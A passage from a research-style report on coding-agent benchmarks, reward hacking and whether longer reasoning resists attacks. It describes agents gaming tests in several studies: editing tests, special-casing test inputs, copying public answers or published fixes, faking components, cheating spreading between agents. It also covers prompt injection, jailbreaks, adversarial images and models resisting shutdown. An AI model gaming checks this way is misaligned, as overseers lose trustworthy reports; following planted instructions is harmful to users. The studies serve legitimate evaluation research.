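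*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of runs by three open-weight models. Runs that included tests after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, compared with runs of similar length that used the same tools and programming language but didn't end with tests. Some of this difference may be because agents that get stuck never reach a final test. The typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the typical successful one, so failed runs did not involve less effort.

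### Passing the tests and passing review

The best-known benchmark for coding agents, SWE-bench, uses problems that people reported in real open-source projects. The agent gets the project as it stood before the problem was fixed, and the benchmark grades the agent's change with the tests that came with the original fix. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these problems, which people screened to remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

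In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported how many of the passing changes were good enough to use. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). Two of them maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and the other two maintain Sphinx, a documentation tool, and pytest, a testing tool. The pull requests covered 95 problems and came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request.

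Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68% of these. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the maintainers' approval rate was 24 percentage points below the automatic test score after this adjustment, and 35 points below without it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for their own inconsistency.

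The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting passing changes: some did not fix the reported problem or had bugs, some broke other parts of the project, and some worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were not meant to judge style, so passing a working but clumsy change is not a false acceptance in the sense used for HumanEval's short test suites. The 24-point gap therefore overstates how often the tests accept broken code.

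Strictness about small flaws does not explain the whole gap. METR also counted a change as good if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, a standard that 85% of the human changes met. By that standard, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompts or feedback could fix many of the problems, so it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The review was also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is now more than a year old, and the study provides little evidence about newer models. The gap seemed to widen over time, but that trend was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only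 models that were the best available when released.

### Grading by a maintainer's standard

A benchmark can include some of what maintainers look for. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one for which more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement classed as a *blocker*, and the other requirements add to the score according to their weight. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, says the maintainers spent about 40 hours on each task and that the benchmark wrongly passes solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified.

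In October 2026 Cognition released a new version, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). The new version has higher standards for correctness and design, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code than those in version 1.1. The table shows the launch scores of six models on both versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
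| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

The six models scored within 8 points of each other on the older version, but their scores span almost 22 points on the newer one. SWE-2 fell from third place to last. The newer tasks are both larger and more strictly graded, so the scores do not show how much each change contributed.

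When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, it reported a FrontierCode 2.0 score of 49.1%, the best in its comparison. The score includes partial credit for solutions that clear the blockers, so it doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's changes.

### Twice the output, no more reverts

If many changes that pass tests are unfit to merge, companies that depend on coding agents might expect to undo a lot of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happened at a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer had told its developers to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

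The average active developer's output more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-written. The typical pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 lines. Yet the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly, and bug fixes were not unusually common in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

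These results are compatible with METR's because the company's developers could correct an agent's work before and after submitting it, while the agents in METR's study got no feedback from reviewers. The company's wrapper included people as well as tests, and the study of the company does not separate their effects.

A revert also requires someone to notice a fault and decide to undo the change. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. With less human scrutiny, some faults may take longer to find. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They read the flat revert rate as evidence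 against a sudden drop in quality, but note that it misses many defects, outages and maintenance problems.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

Incomplete tests let wrong code through by accident. An agent that can see the tests can also write code just to pass them, without solving the task. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what was wanted. Reward hacking is hard to count in ordinary benchmarks because shortcuts and real solutions both pass.

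Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, solved this problem by making tasks that no correct program can pass. They took tasks from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might be to write a function that counts certain numbers between 10 and 20. The right answer is 2, but the altered test requires 3. In a second version, called conflicting, they kept the original test and added one requiring a different result, so no consistent program can pass both.

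The researchers told the agents to follow the instructions wherever they conflicted with the tests, to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and report any faulty test. A program that passes must therefore have violated the specification, so the pass rate is the cheating rate. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers also confirmed that the original human fix failed the altered tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one answer had been altered, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench puzzles. The next table covers the conflicting versions, and its last column shows the results when the agent could end the task at any point by flagging it for a person.

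| Model | Tasks | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with a way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | SWE-bench | 49% | | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | SWE-bench | 50% | 55% | |
| GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench | 1% | 92% | |
| o3 | LiveCodeBench | 33% | over 85% | |

Careful wording nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on the puzzles but reduced it much less in large projects with many files. Giving the models a way out worked well for the two OpenAI models but much less well for Claude Opus 4.1.

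The agents cheated in four main ways. They edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a test's particular inputs, changed how the program compares values, or made it return different outputs for the same input. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 regularly used all four.

These differences affect which defences work. Making the tests read-only was particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mostly by editing them, but it left the other three methods available. Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost nothing, but the agents then solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

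Test feedback helps agents correct mistakes but also gives them more chances to cheat. When Zhong and colleagues let agents submit several times and see which tests failed, the average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the conflicting versions rose from 33% to 38%.

Having another model read the agent's work was only a partial safeguard. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. In one case, the reviewing model accepted the agent's explanation that the wrong behaviour was for compatibility with older versions of the software.

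ImpossibleBench tests agents on tasks that no honest solution can pass, so its cheating rates do not measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. But an agent working on a real project can face the same situation whenever one of the project's tests is wrong.

### Pressing for a higher score

Agents also take shortcuts when an honest solution is possible but the user keeps asking for more. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) gave 13 agents 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from public competitions. Each agent had to build a model to predict something, such as the price of a house. The agent's files included training data and a public evaluation set with the right answers. The researchers hid a second, private evaluation set.

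After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the public score and asked for another improvement. The agent could raise the score by building a better model or by using the public answers directly. In 403 of 1,326 runs (30%), it used the answers at least once, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 agents. The rate was 61% for the GPT family and 27% for the Claude family, and GPT-5.4 did it in 97% of its runs.

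Anyone who looked only at the public score would have missed the problem. In a smaller preliminary experiment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on the public set in all ten runs but averaged about 81% accuracy on the private set.

Agents that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit the public ones more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds. Thirteen agents from four model families are a small sample, so part of the correlation may reflect how particular companies train their models rather than capability.

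In further experiments, stronger pressure from the user made the first exploit appear earlier, at round 4 on average instead of about round 20. Adding an explicit ban cut exploitation from 100% to 8.3% in these experiments, but in ImpossibleBench's SWE-bench tests, agents broke an explicit rule about half the time.

### Looking up the published fix

Another weakness of SWE-Bench Pro is that its tasks come from public projects that have already fixed the bugs, so an agent with internet access can copy the fix. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own coding model. Cursor used a model to review the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the known fix, mostly from the web and sometimes from the project's stored history, instead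 of working it out.

Cursor then repeated the benchmark with the history sealed and internet access restricted. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point, and GPT models generally lost less than the newer Claude models.

Blocking access lowered Opus 4.8's score by only 14 points. If the model had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, it did so on about 55% of all tasks, and it could apparently pass about three-quarters of those without help. Dan and colleagues, who revised SWE-Bench Pro, report something similar for another frontier model. That model passed 351 tasks by copying published solutions word for word, and it still passed 237 of them (68%) after they blocked the site.

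Copying a published fix is often sensible in real work, where a user may only want the bug gone. On a benchmark, it makes the score a misleading measure of how well the agent would fix a new bug. FrontierCode 1.1 therefore separates legitimate internet use from consulting pages that contain the solution, and gives flagged runs a score of zero, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Dan and colleagues went further in their revised benchmark and blocked all network connections except the one to the model. This stopped agents from looking up fixes, but a few that could no longer download a missing component made a fake one outside the code they were submitting. The fakes passed the tests in the agent's own workspace but failed when the researchers applied only the submitted code to a fresh copy of the project and ran the tests there. Without that second check, some agents would have passed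 by faking components instead of copying fixes.

The fresh copy does not catch a forgery inside the submitted code, so the researchers look for those separately. Even with the network blocked, a model could recall a fix it saw in training, because all the fixes are older than the models tested.

### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, partly because many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July.

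OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and this review found 200 broken. In a separate review, five experienced engineers examined each flagged task, and their judgements put the number at 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

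Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. The engineers identified weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents did so in only 4.1%, so the agents may have missed some weak tests.

Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired 391 of them, many with small changes to the grading files. They dropped another 89. One task was to write a program that lists the applications on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". Once the instructions specified omitting ".app", all five systems in the comparison passed. The next table sorts the repaired and dropped tasks by main defect.

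| Defect | Repaired | Dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment at fault | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

By this count, 403 tasks had defects that could fail correct code, and only 56 had defects that made the task too easy or could let incomplete code pass. Part of the difference may come from how the reviewers found the defects. One of their audits examined failed runs, and wrong code that passes is easier to overlook than correct code that fails. METR found wrong solutions by asking maintainers to read code that had passed.

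After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%, and Haiku 5.5, the weakest system tested, solved 87.2%. Opus 5 had helped to find the faulty tasks, which may have favoured it slightly, but Fable 5.1 reached 99.1% without helping, which suggests that any advantage was small. Most of the strongest systems' remaining failures on the old benchmark were therefore probably due to faults in the benchmark. The new scores do not show that maintainers would merge 99% of the code, because the engineers left the hidden tests almost unchanged and wrote no new ones to fill gaps.

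Faulty tests can also reward dishonest agents. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the tests visible to the agent are wrong in ten of them. An agent that writes a correct program every time scores 90. Another agent solves only 82 of the other 90 tasks but cheats on all ten faulty ones, so it scores 92 and ranks higher. Copying a published fix has a similar advantage, since the fix will pass even an unreasonable test that someone wrote to match it. Some of the tasks that agents passed before researchers blocked the internet, and failed afterward, may therefore have been failed with correct solutions that the tests rejected.

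### Copying a cheat that passed

One false acceptance can also affect other agents when they share their work. Vaid (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using puzzles from ImpossibleBench that contained one wrong test. Agents were instructed not to bypass the tests or write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. The 17 experiments involved about 20,000 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

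When the Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

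In later experiments, agents could read a record of code their teammates had submitted. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests, including the wrong one. The table shows how many agents cheated, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

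Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases with an accepted cheat in the record. It was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, so the result may not hold for others. Still, it shows that at least one current model can follow the rules despite pressure to break them to pass a test.

The formula for repeated sampling assumes that attempts are independent, but a shared record makes them dependent. Once a faulty test accepts one cheat, later submissions are more likely to be cheats, and the test will accept those too.

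Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the code in the record, nearly always marked as rejected, and 34% of them still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat gives other agents both permission and a method. A rejection may remove the permission, but agents can still copy the working code.

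Cheating also carried over to new puzzles within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one puzzle, 70% of agents cheated on the next puzzle, whose record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. The rate was 39%, close to that 32%, when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. Nothing in these networks was labelled as accepted. On the first puzzle, with one cheater planted in each network, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. The share reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. On a second puzzle, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

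Warnings were much less effective once the tests had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did when it was marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the other agents before then. The experiments did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop agents copying them.

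## Does longer reasoning make a model harder to fool?

Longer reasoning makes a language model harder to fool when its instructions are clear and it has read its input correctly. It helps much less when the instructions are ambiguous, or when an altered image has misled the part of the model that processes pictures. Unlike a coding agent, which learns something new each time it runs a test, a model that only reasons gets no new information.

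### Reasoning compared with search

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. The steps are made of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a developer can make the model use more or fewer of them. Writing more steps puts more computation into a single problem, as a game program's search does, and the model can try one approach, find a contradiction and switch to another.

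The search in a Go program is more systematic, though, because it returns to neglected moves as their scores rise. A reasoning model has only the text it has written so far. Nothing makes it return to an idea it dropped, and an early mistake stays in the text, where it can affect every later step. The same model usually writes each step and judges whether it is sound, without game rules, tests or a proof checker to confirm the judgment. It also lacks the competing answers that helped Gemini check its own work.

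Longer reasoning can still help, because a model often has the information it needs but fails to use it. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a document in which someone has planted an instruction. The model may follow the instruction if it reasons only briefly, but with more reasoning it can work out that the instruction came from the document, not the user.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI attacked two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning. They did not train the models to resist these attacks.

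The clearest tests used arithmetic and competition mathematics. Each prompt contained a problem, a marked block of text, and an instruction to ignore the block. The attacker could write anything in the block and tried to make the model give a particular wrong answer: 42, the right answer plus one, or the right answer times seven. In one attack, the block held many examples of the wrong behaviour. In another, a second language model wrote the block, received the target's response, and tried again up to 25 times.

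More examples made the first attack more successful, but for any fixed number of examples, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In some tests the rate rose before it fell. Zaremba and colleagues think this happened because a model that reasoned very little could not properly carry out the attacker's instruction, such as multiplying the answer by seven.

In a test closer to real use, researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page that contained the answer. They added instructions to the page telling the model to output a certain word instead. In most settings, more reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

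Reasoning was less effective against an attacker with access to the model's internals. This attacker could replace part of the prompt with numbers chosen by an optimization program, which ordinary users cannot do. With no limit on the size of the numbers, the attack soon succeeded nearly every time. With a limit, more reasoning helped on almost all tasks, but an attacker who controlled enough of the prompt still often succeeded.

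Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview produce content that OpenAI's policies prohibit, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady. When the researchers reused successful prompts from the other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Longer reasoning made attacks succeed less often, but a person who kept trying could still succeed.

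### Clear rules and ambiguous rules

People agree on the right answer to a sum but often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. For example, a general account of how plagiarists have avoided detection could help a teacher or a dishonest student.

Longer reasoning gave little protection when an attacking model could reword harmful requests. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the rules and the grading, not to a failure of reasoning. The attacker usually began by removing any sign of harmful intent, and the policy might then allow an answer. But the automatic grader still judged the answer against the original request, so even a model that applied its policy perfectly could be counted as successfully attacked.

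They compare the policy to a law and the model to a judge. More time helps a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it does not close a loophole in the law. In this report's terms, the loophole is a fault in the specification, as it was when Lean correctly checked a proof of the wrong statement.

Reasoning did help against 35 known *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to make a model break its rules. The researchers combined each jailbreak with 60 prohibited requests and scored the models on the average of the worst tenth of responses to each request. Scores rose almost steadily with more reasoning, although the policies were no clearer than before. A likely reason is that many jailbreaks try to distract the model from a rule that plainly applies, whereas rewording a request can change whether the rule applies.

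Zaremba and colleagues list four conditions for safe behaviour under attack. Suitable rules must exist, and the model must know them, be able to tell instructions from data, and apply the rules to unfamiliar cases. They show that longer reasoning helps with the last condition, but do not claim that it helps with the other three.

### Open models and visible reasoning

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, setting the length of their reasoning at limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model reached its limit, they made it answer at once, and if it stopped early, they added "Wait" to make it continue.

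The results resembled OpenAI's when judged by final answers alone. One model, QwQ-32B, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with the shortest reasoning and 75% with the longest. Its success rate at protecting a secret in its prompt rose from about 60% to 80%. Length made little difference on harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every length. Wu and colleagues also suggest ambiguity as the reason.

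The results reversed when the researchers judged the reasoning itself, which open models and some commercial services show to users. The reasoning of R1-Qwen-14B was free of the attacker's planted content about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. Its protection of secrets fell by roughly 60%, and the models' scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40%.

A short calculation explains the direction of the change. If each token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that a text of L tokens reveals it somewhere is at least

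1 − (1 − p)^L

This formula has the same form as the one for coverage, but here the extra attempts help the attacker. If p is one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. Assuming a constant risk per token is too simple to predict the measured rates, but even if the risk varies, adding visible text can never undo an earlier leak.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password leaked in the reasoning does as much damage as one leaked in the answer, but if the attacker wants to change the final answer, a planted instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence, because a model that uses tools while it reasons can take a harmful action before it reaches a safe answer, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal hidden reasoning.

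### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) looks for tasks on which longer reasoning makes the final answer worse. In the simplest task, the prompt says that you have an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant Python code or statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits you have, to which the correct answer is always two.

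The researchers varied reasoning length either by asking for more or less reasoning, or by letting the model choose, collecting five responses to each question and sorting them by length. The table shows some of the largest changes, along with results from a multiple-choice test of whether a model accepts being switched off.

| Task | Model | Length set by | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning |
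|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, irrelevant numbers | Claude Opus 4 | researchers | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | researchers | nearly 100% | about 80% |
| Counting, five irrelevant statements | DeepSeek R1 | model | 70% | 30% |
| Accepts being switched off | Claude Sonnet 4 | researchers | 60% | 47% |
| Accepts being switched off | o3 | researchers | 72% | 76% |

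DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most, but this is weak evidence that length caused the errors. A response may run long because the model is already having trouble with the question, and accuracy did not drop when the researchers set the length. Claude Opus 4's decline is better evidence, since its accuracy fell when they asked for more reasoning. In its longer responses, it often reached the simple answer, then went back to the irrelevant details and got the question wrong.

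The models also misread trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One prompt included the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, followed by a question about how many rooms there were. Models recognized the birthday paradox and applied its complicated mathematics. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because the statements made the puzzle harder to recognize.

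Another task was to predict students' grades from their habits. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Including 8 or 16 students with known grades in the prompt largely corrected this. The examples gave the model outside evidence to check its assumptions about what affects grades, which reasoning alone had not provided.

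Gema and colleagues found that on logic puzzles, a model's longer responses were usually less accurate than its shorter ones when it chose the length itself, but the results were mixed when the researchers set the length. They found no such decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. They designed their tasks to expose the problem, so the results show that extra reasoning can reinforce a bad approach, not that it usually does.

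An attacker may be able to manipulate how long a model reasons. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason much less than usual, which left it more vulnerable to other attacks, though the prompt worked less well on o1-preview. Developers can watch for suspiciously short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning can also be a bad sign. At every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in a typical case. The model sometimes got stuck in an unproductive loop, and the researchers warn that an attacker could cause such loops deliberately.

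### Altered images

In OpenAI's study, longer reasoning also gave only limited protection against altered pictures. The study used 200 photographs altered slightly to mislead other models. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of them with little reasoning and 39% with the most. It also misclassified about 10% of the unaltered photographs, so the alterations did not cause every error.

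One explanation, proposed in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), is that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. Further reasoning can help a model follow its instructions only if the model understands the altered picture well enough to apply them. A model trained on altered pictures and on ordinary instructions may be able to combine the two.

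Researchers tested whether longer reasoning makes a model harder to fool, using three related models with different amounts of training on altered images. An attacker with full access to the model changed a picture's pixels step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer, such as calling a football a cube. The researchers then told the model to trust a written description over the picture if the two disagreed, and repeated the description up to five times as a crude way of adding computation.

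With large alterations, the attacker needed 6 steps on average to fool the model without special training, or 7 when the description was repeated five times. For the model with the most training, the average rose from 25 steps to 63. Adding the instruction and description once had already raised it to 51, and the further rise to 63 is uncertain because the averages come from only 12 settings. The attacks still tended to succeed eventually, so the defence mainly made them take more steps. With smaller alterations, the average for a lightly trained model also rose, from 19 steps to 27, and the attacker could not fool the most heavily trained model within 100 steps.

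The researchers also reused the 200 photographs to compare immediate answers with answers that followed a written description and some reasoning. The first three models chose from 30 labels, and the last two, which are much larger, chose from 1,000.

| Model | Training on altered images | Accuracy, original photographs | Accuracy, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | none | 69.5%, then 82.0% | 38.0%, then 44.5% |
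| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | light | 61.5%, then 71.0% | 56.0%, then 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | heavy | 62.0%, then 72.5% | 62.0%, then 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | none | 63.5%, then 68.5% | 27.0%, then 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | none | 57.0%, then 67.5% | 13.0%, then 18.0% |

Reasoning helped the two specially trained models as much on the altered photographs as on the originals. For the other models, the gain on the altered photographs was about half as large, or smaller. These differences are small for 200 pictures. On the altered set, LLaVA gained 13 correct answers and FARE-LLaVA gained 19. In a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion, thousands of tokens of reasoning made InternVL 3.5, a model trained to reason at length, significantly more robust only after the researchers retrained the part that processes images.

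In one test, the researchers had each of the three LLaVA models describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, then gave only the description to Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify. The untrained model described an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. The lightly trained model described a black duck, and Claude chose "drake" both times. The heavily trained model described a black bird, possibly a duck, and Claude chose the wrong bird with little reasoning but the right one with more.

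Claude could not have recovered the bird from a description of a swimmer. The same limit applies inside a single model that reads the picture once and then reasons in text. Let e(x) be the numbers that its image-processing part, the *encoder*, produces from a picture x. The rest of the model works from e(x) and the question. If two pictures have

e(x₁) = e(x₂)

then the model has the same information about both, and no amount of reasoning can distinguish them. Most alterations probably leave some useful information, which would explain why o1 recovered a few points. KataGo had a similar problem, since even millions of visits relied on a network that misjudged rings.

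Retraining the encoder addresses the cause, but both specially trained LLaVA models were less accurate than the ordinary one on the original photographs. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend this training mainly for uses where security matters, and the 2026 conference version of *Get RICH or Die Scaling* advises combining it with extra reasoning. Most of the models they tested were small, and they leave training the largest models this way to future work.

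### Easy pictures that current models misread

Perception also limits current models when nobody is attacking them. Even the best models answered the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* inconsistently, and 73% of all wrong answers were on visual perception questions. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning produced far smaller gains on those questions than on text and symbols. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and counting to four needs little reasoning once the model has seen which mugs are steaming.

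The benchmark does not show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. Each of the top five models also gave at least one right answer in every family of questions. Many of their errors are therefore inconsistencies rather than blind spots in the strict sense, and trying again will sometimes fix them.

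Other tests also point to perception as a source of failure. *VRIQ* (2026), a set of visual reasoning puzzles, attributes 56% of failures to perception alone, 43% to perception and reasoning together, and only 1% to reasoning alone. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) reports that extra computation helps a lot on problems with several steps but only a little on perception. Open models often did worse when they repeatedly revised their own answers, but sampling several answers and choosing one with an external verifier worked.

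In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.9% on Roboflow's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* with low reasoning effort and 94.0% with high effort. That is about 15% fewer errors, although the gain is close to the variation between runs.

*Position*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that the order of the steps causes the problem. Current models encode the picture and then reason in text, by which time they may have lost spatial details that are hard to put into words. If so, it might help to let a model go back to the picture, for example to enlarge part of it and encode that part again.

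Tools for inspecting images have not solved the problem so far. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models such tools and let them run code to answer 161 questions about scientific images. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, answered 103 of them correctly on all three tries. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%. Models often answered wrongly even after a long inspection. The questions also require scientific interpretation, so the scores do not measure perception alone.

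Different models also make some of the same visual errors. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of a library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that there was too little space. Elorian sells visual-reasoning models and chose its examples to show such failures, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens. But on this question, neither taking a majority vote nor asking another of these models would have revealed the mistake.

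## Does training against a verifier remove faults or conceal them?

Search, sampling and longer reasoning leave the model unchanged, so a fault that a wrapper catches on one question can recur on the next. Developers can also train the model on the verifier's verdicts, which can remove a fault if the verifier judges it correctly. But if the verifier accepts a kind of wrong answer, training makes such answers more common. And if developers penalize only the visible signs of a fault, training may remove those signs without fixing the fault.

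### Using a verdict once and training on it

Suppose 99% of a model's programs are honest attempts, and half of those work and pass the tests. The other 1% exploit a hole in the tests and always pass. If a system uses the tests only to choose what to submit, about 2% of the accepted programs are exploits. The model has not changed, so 1% of its programs for the next task are exploits again.

Now suppose the developers retrain the model after each round so that it produces exploits and honest attempts in the proportions that passed. The second round starts from 2%, the third from about 4%. If e is the pass rate of exploits and h is the pass rate of honest attempts, then after k rounds

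odds of an exploit = starting odds · (e/h)^k

| Rounds of training | Exploits, if 50% of honest attempts pass | Exploits, if 90% of honest attempts pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 91% | 2.8% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 7.7% |

After ten rounds in which honest attempts succeed 50% of the time, the overall pass rate rises from 50.5% to 95.6%, but the share of programs that really work falls from 49.5% to 4.4%. Actual training is more complicated, partly because honest attempts also improve. The formula still shows why exploits spread fastest on tasks the model can't yet do honestly.

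### How a network learns from its own search

AlphaZero's training works in a similar way, but with a search in place of the tests. As described earlier, training pulls the network's predicted result v towards the real result z, and its probability p(a) for each move a towards the search's probability π(a). Leaving out a term that keeps the network's weights small, Silver and colleagues do this by training the network to reduce

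(z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a)

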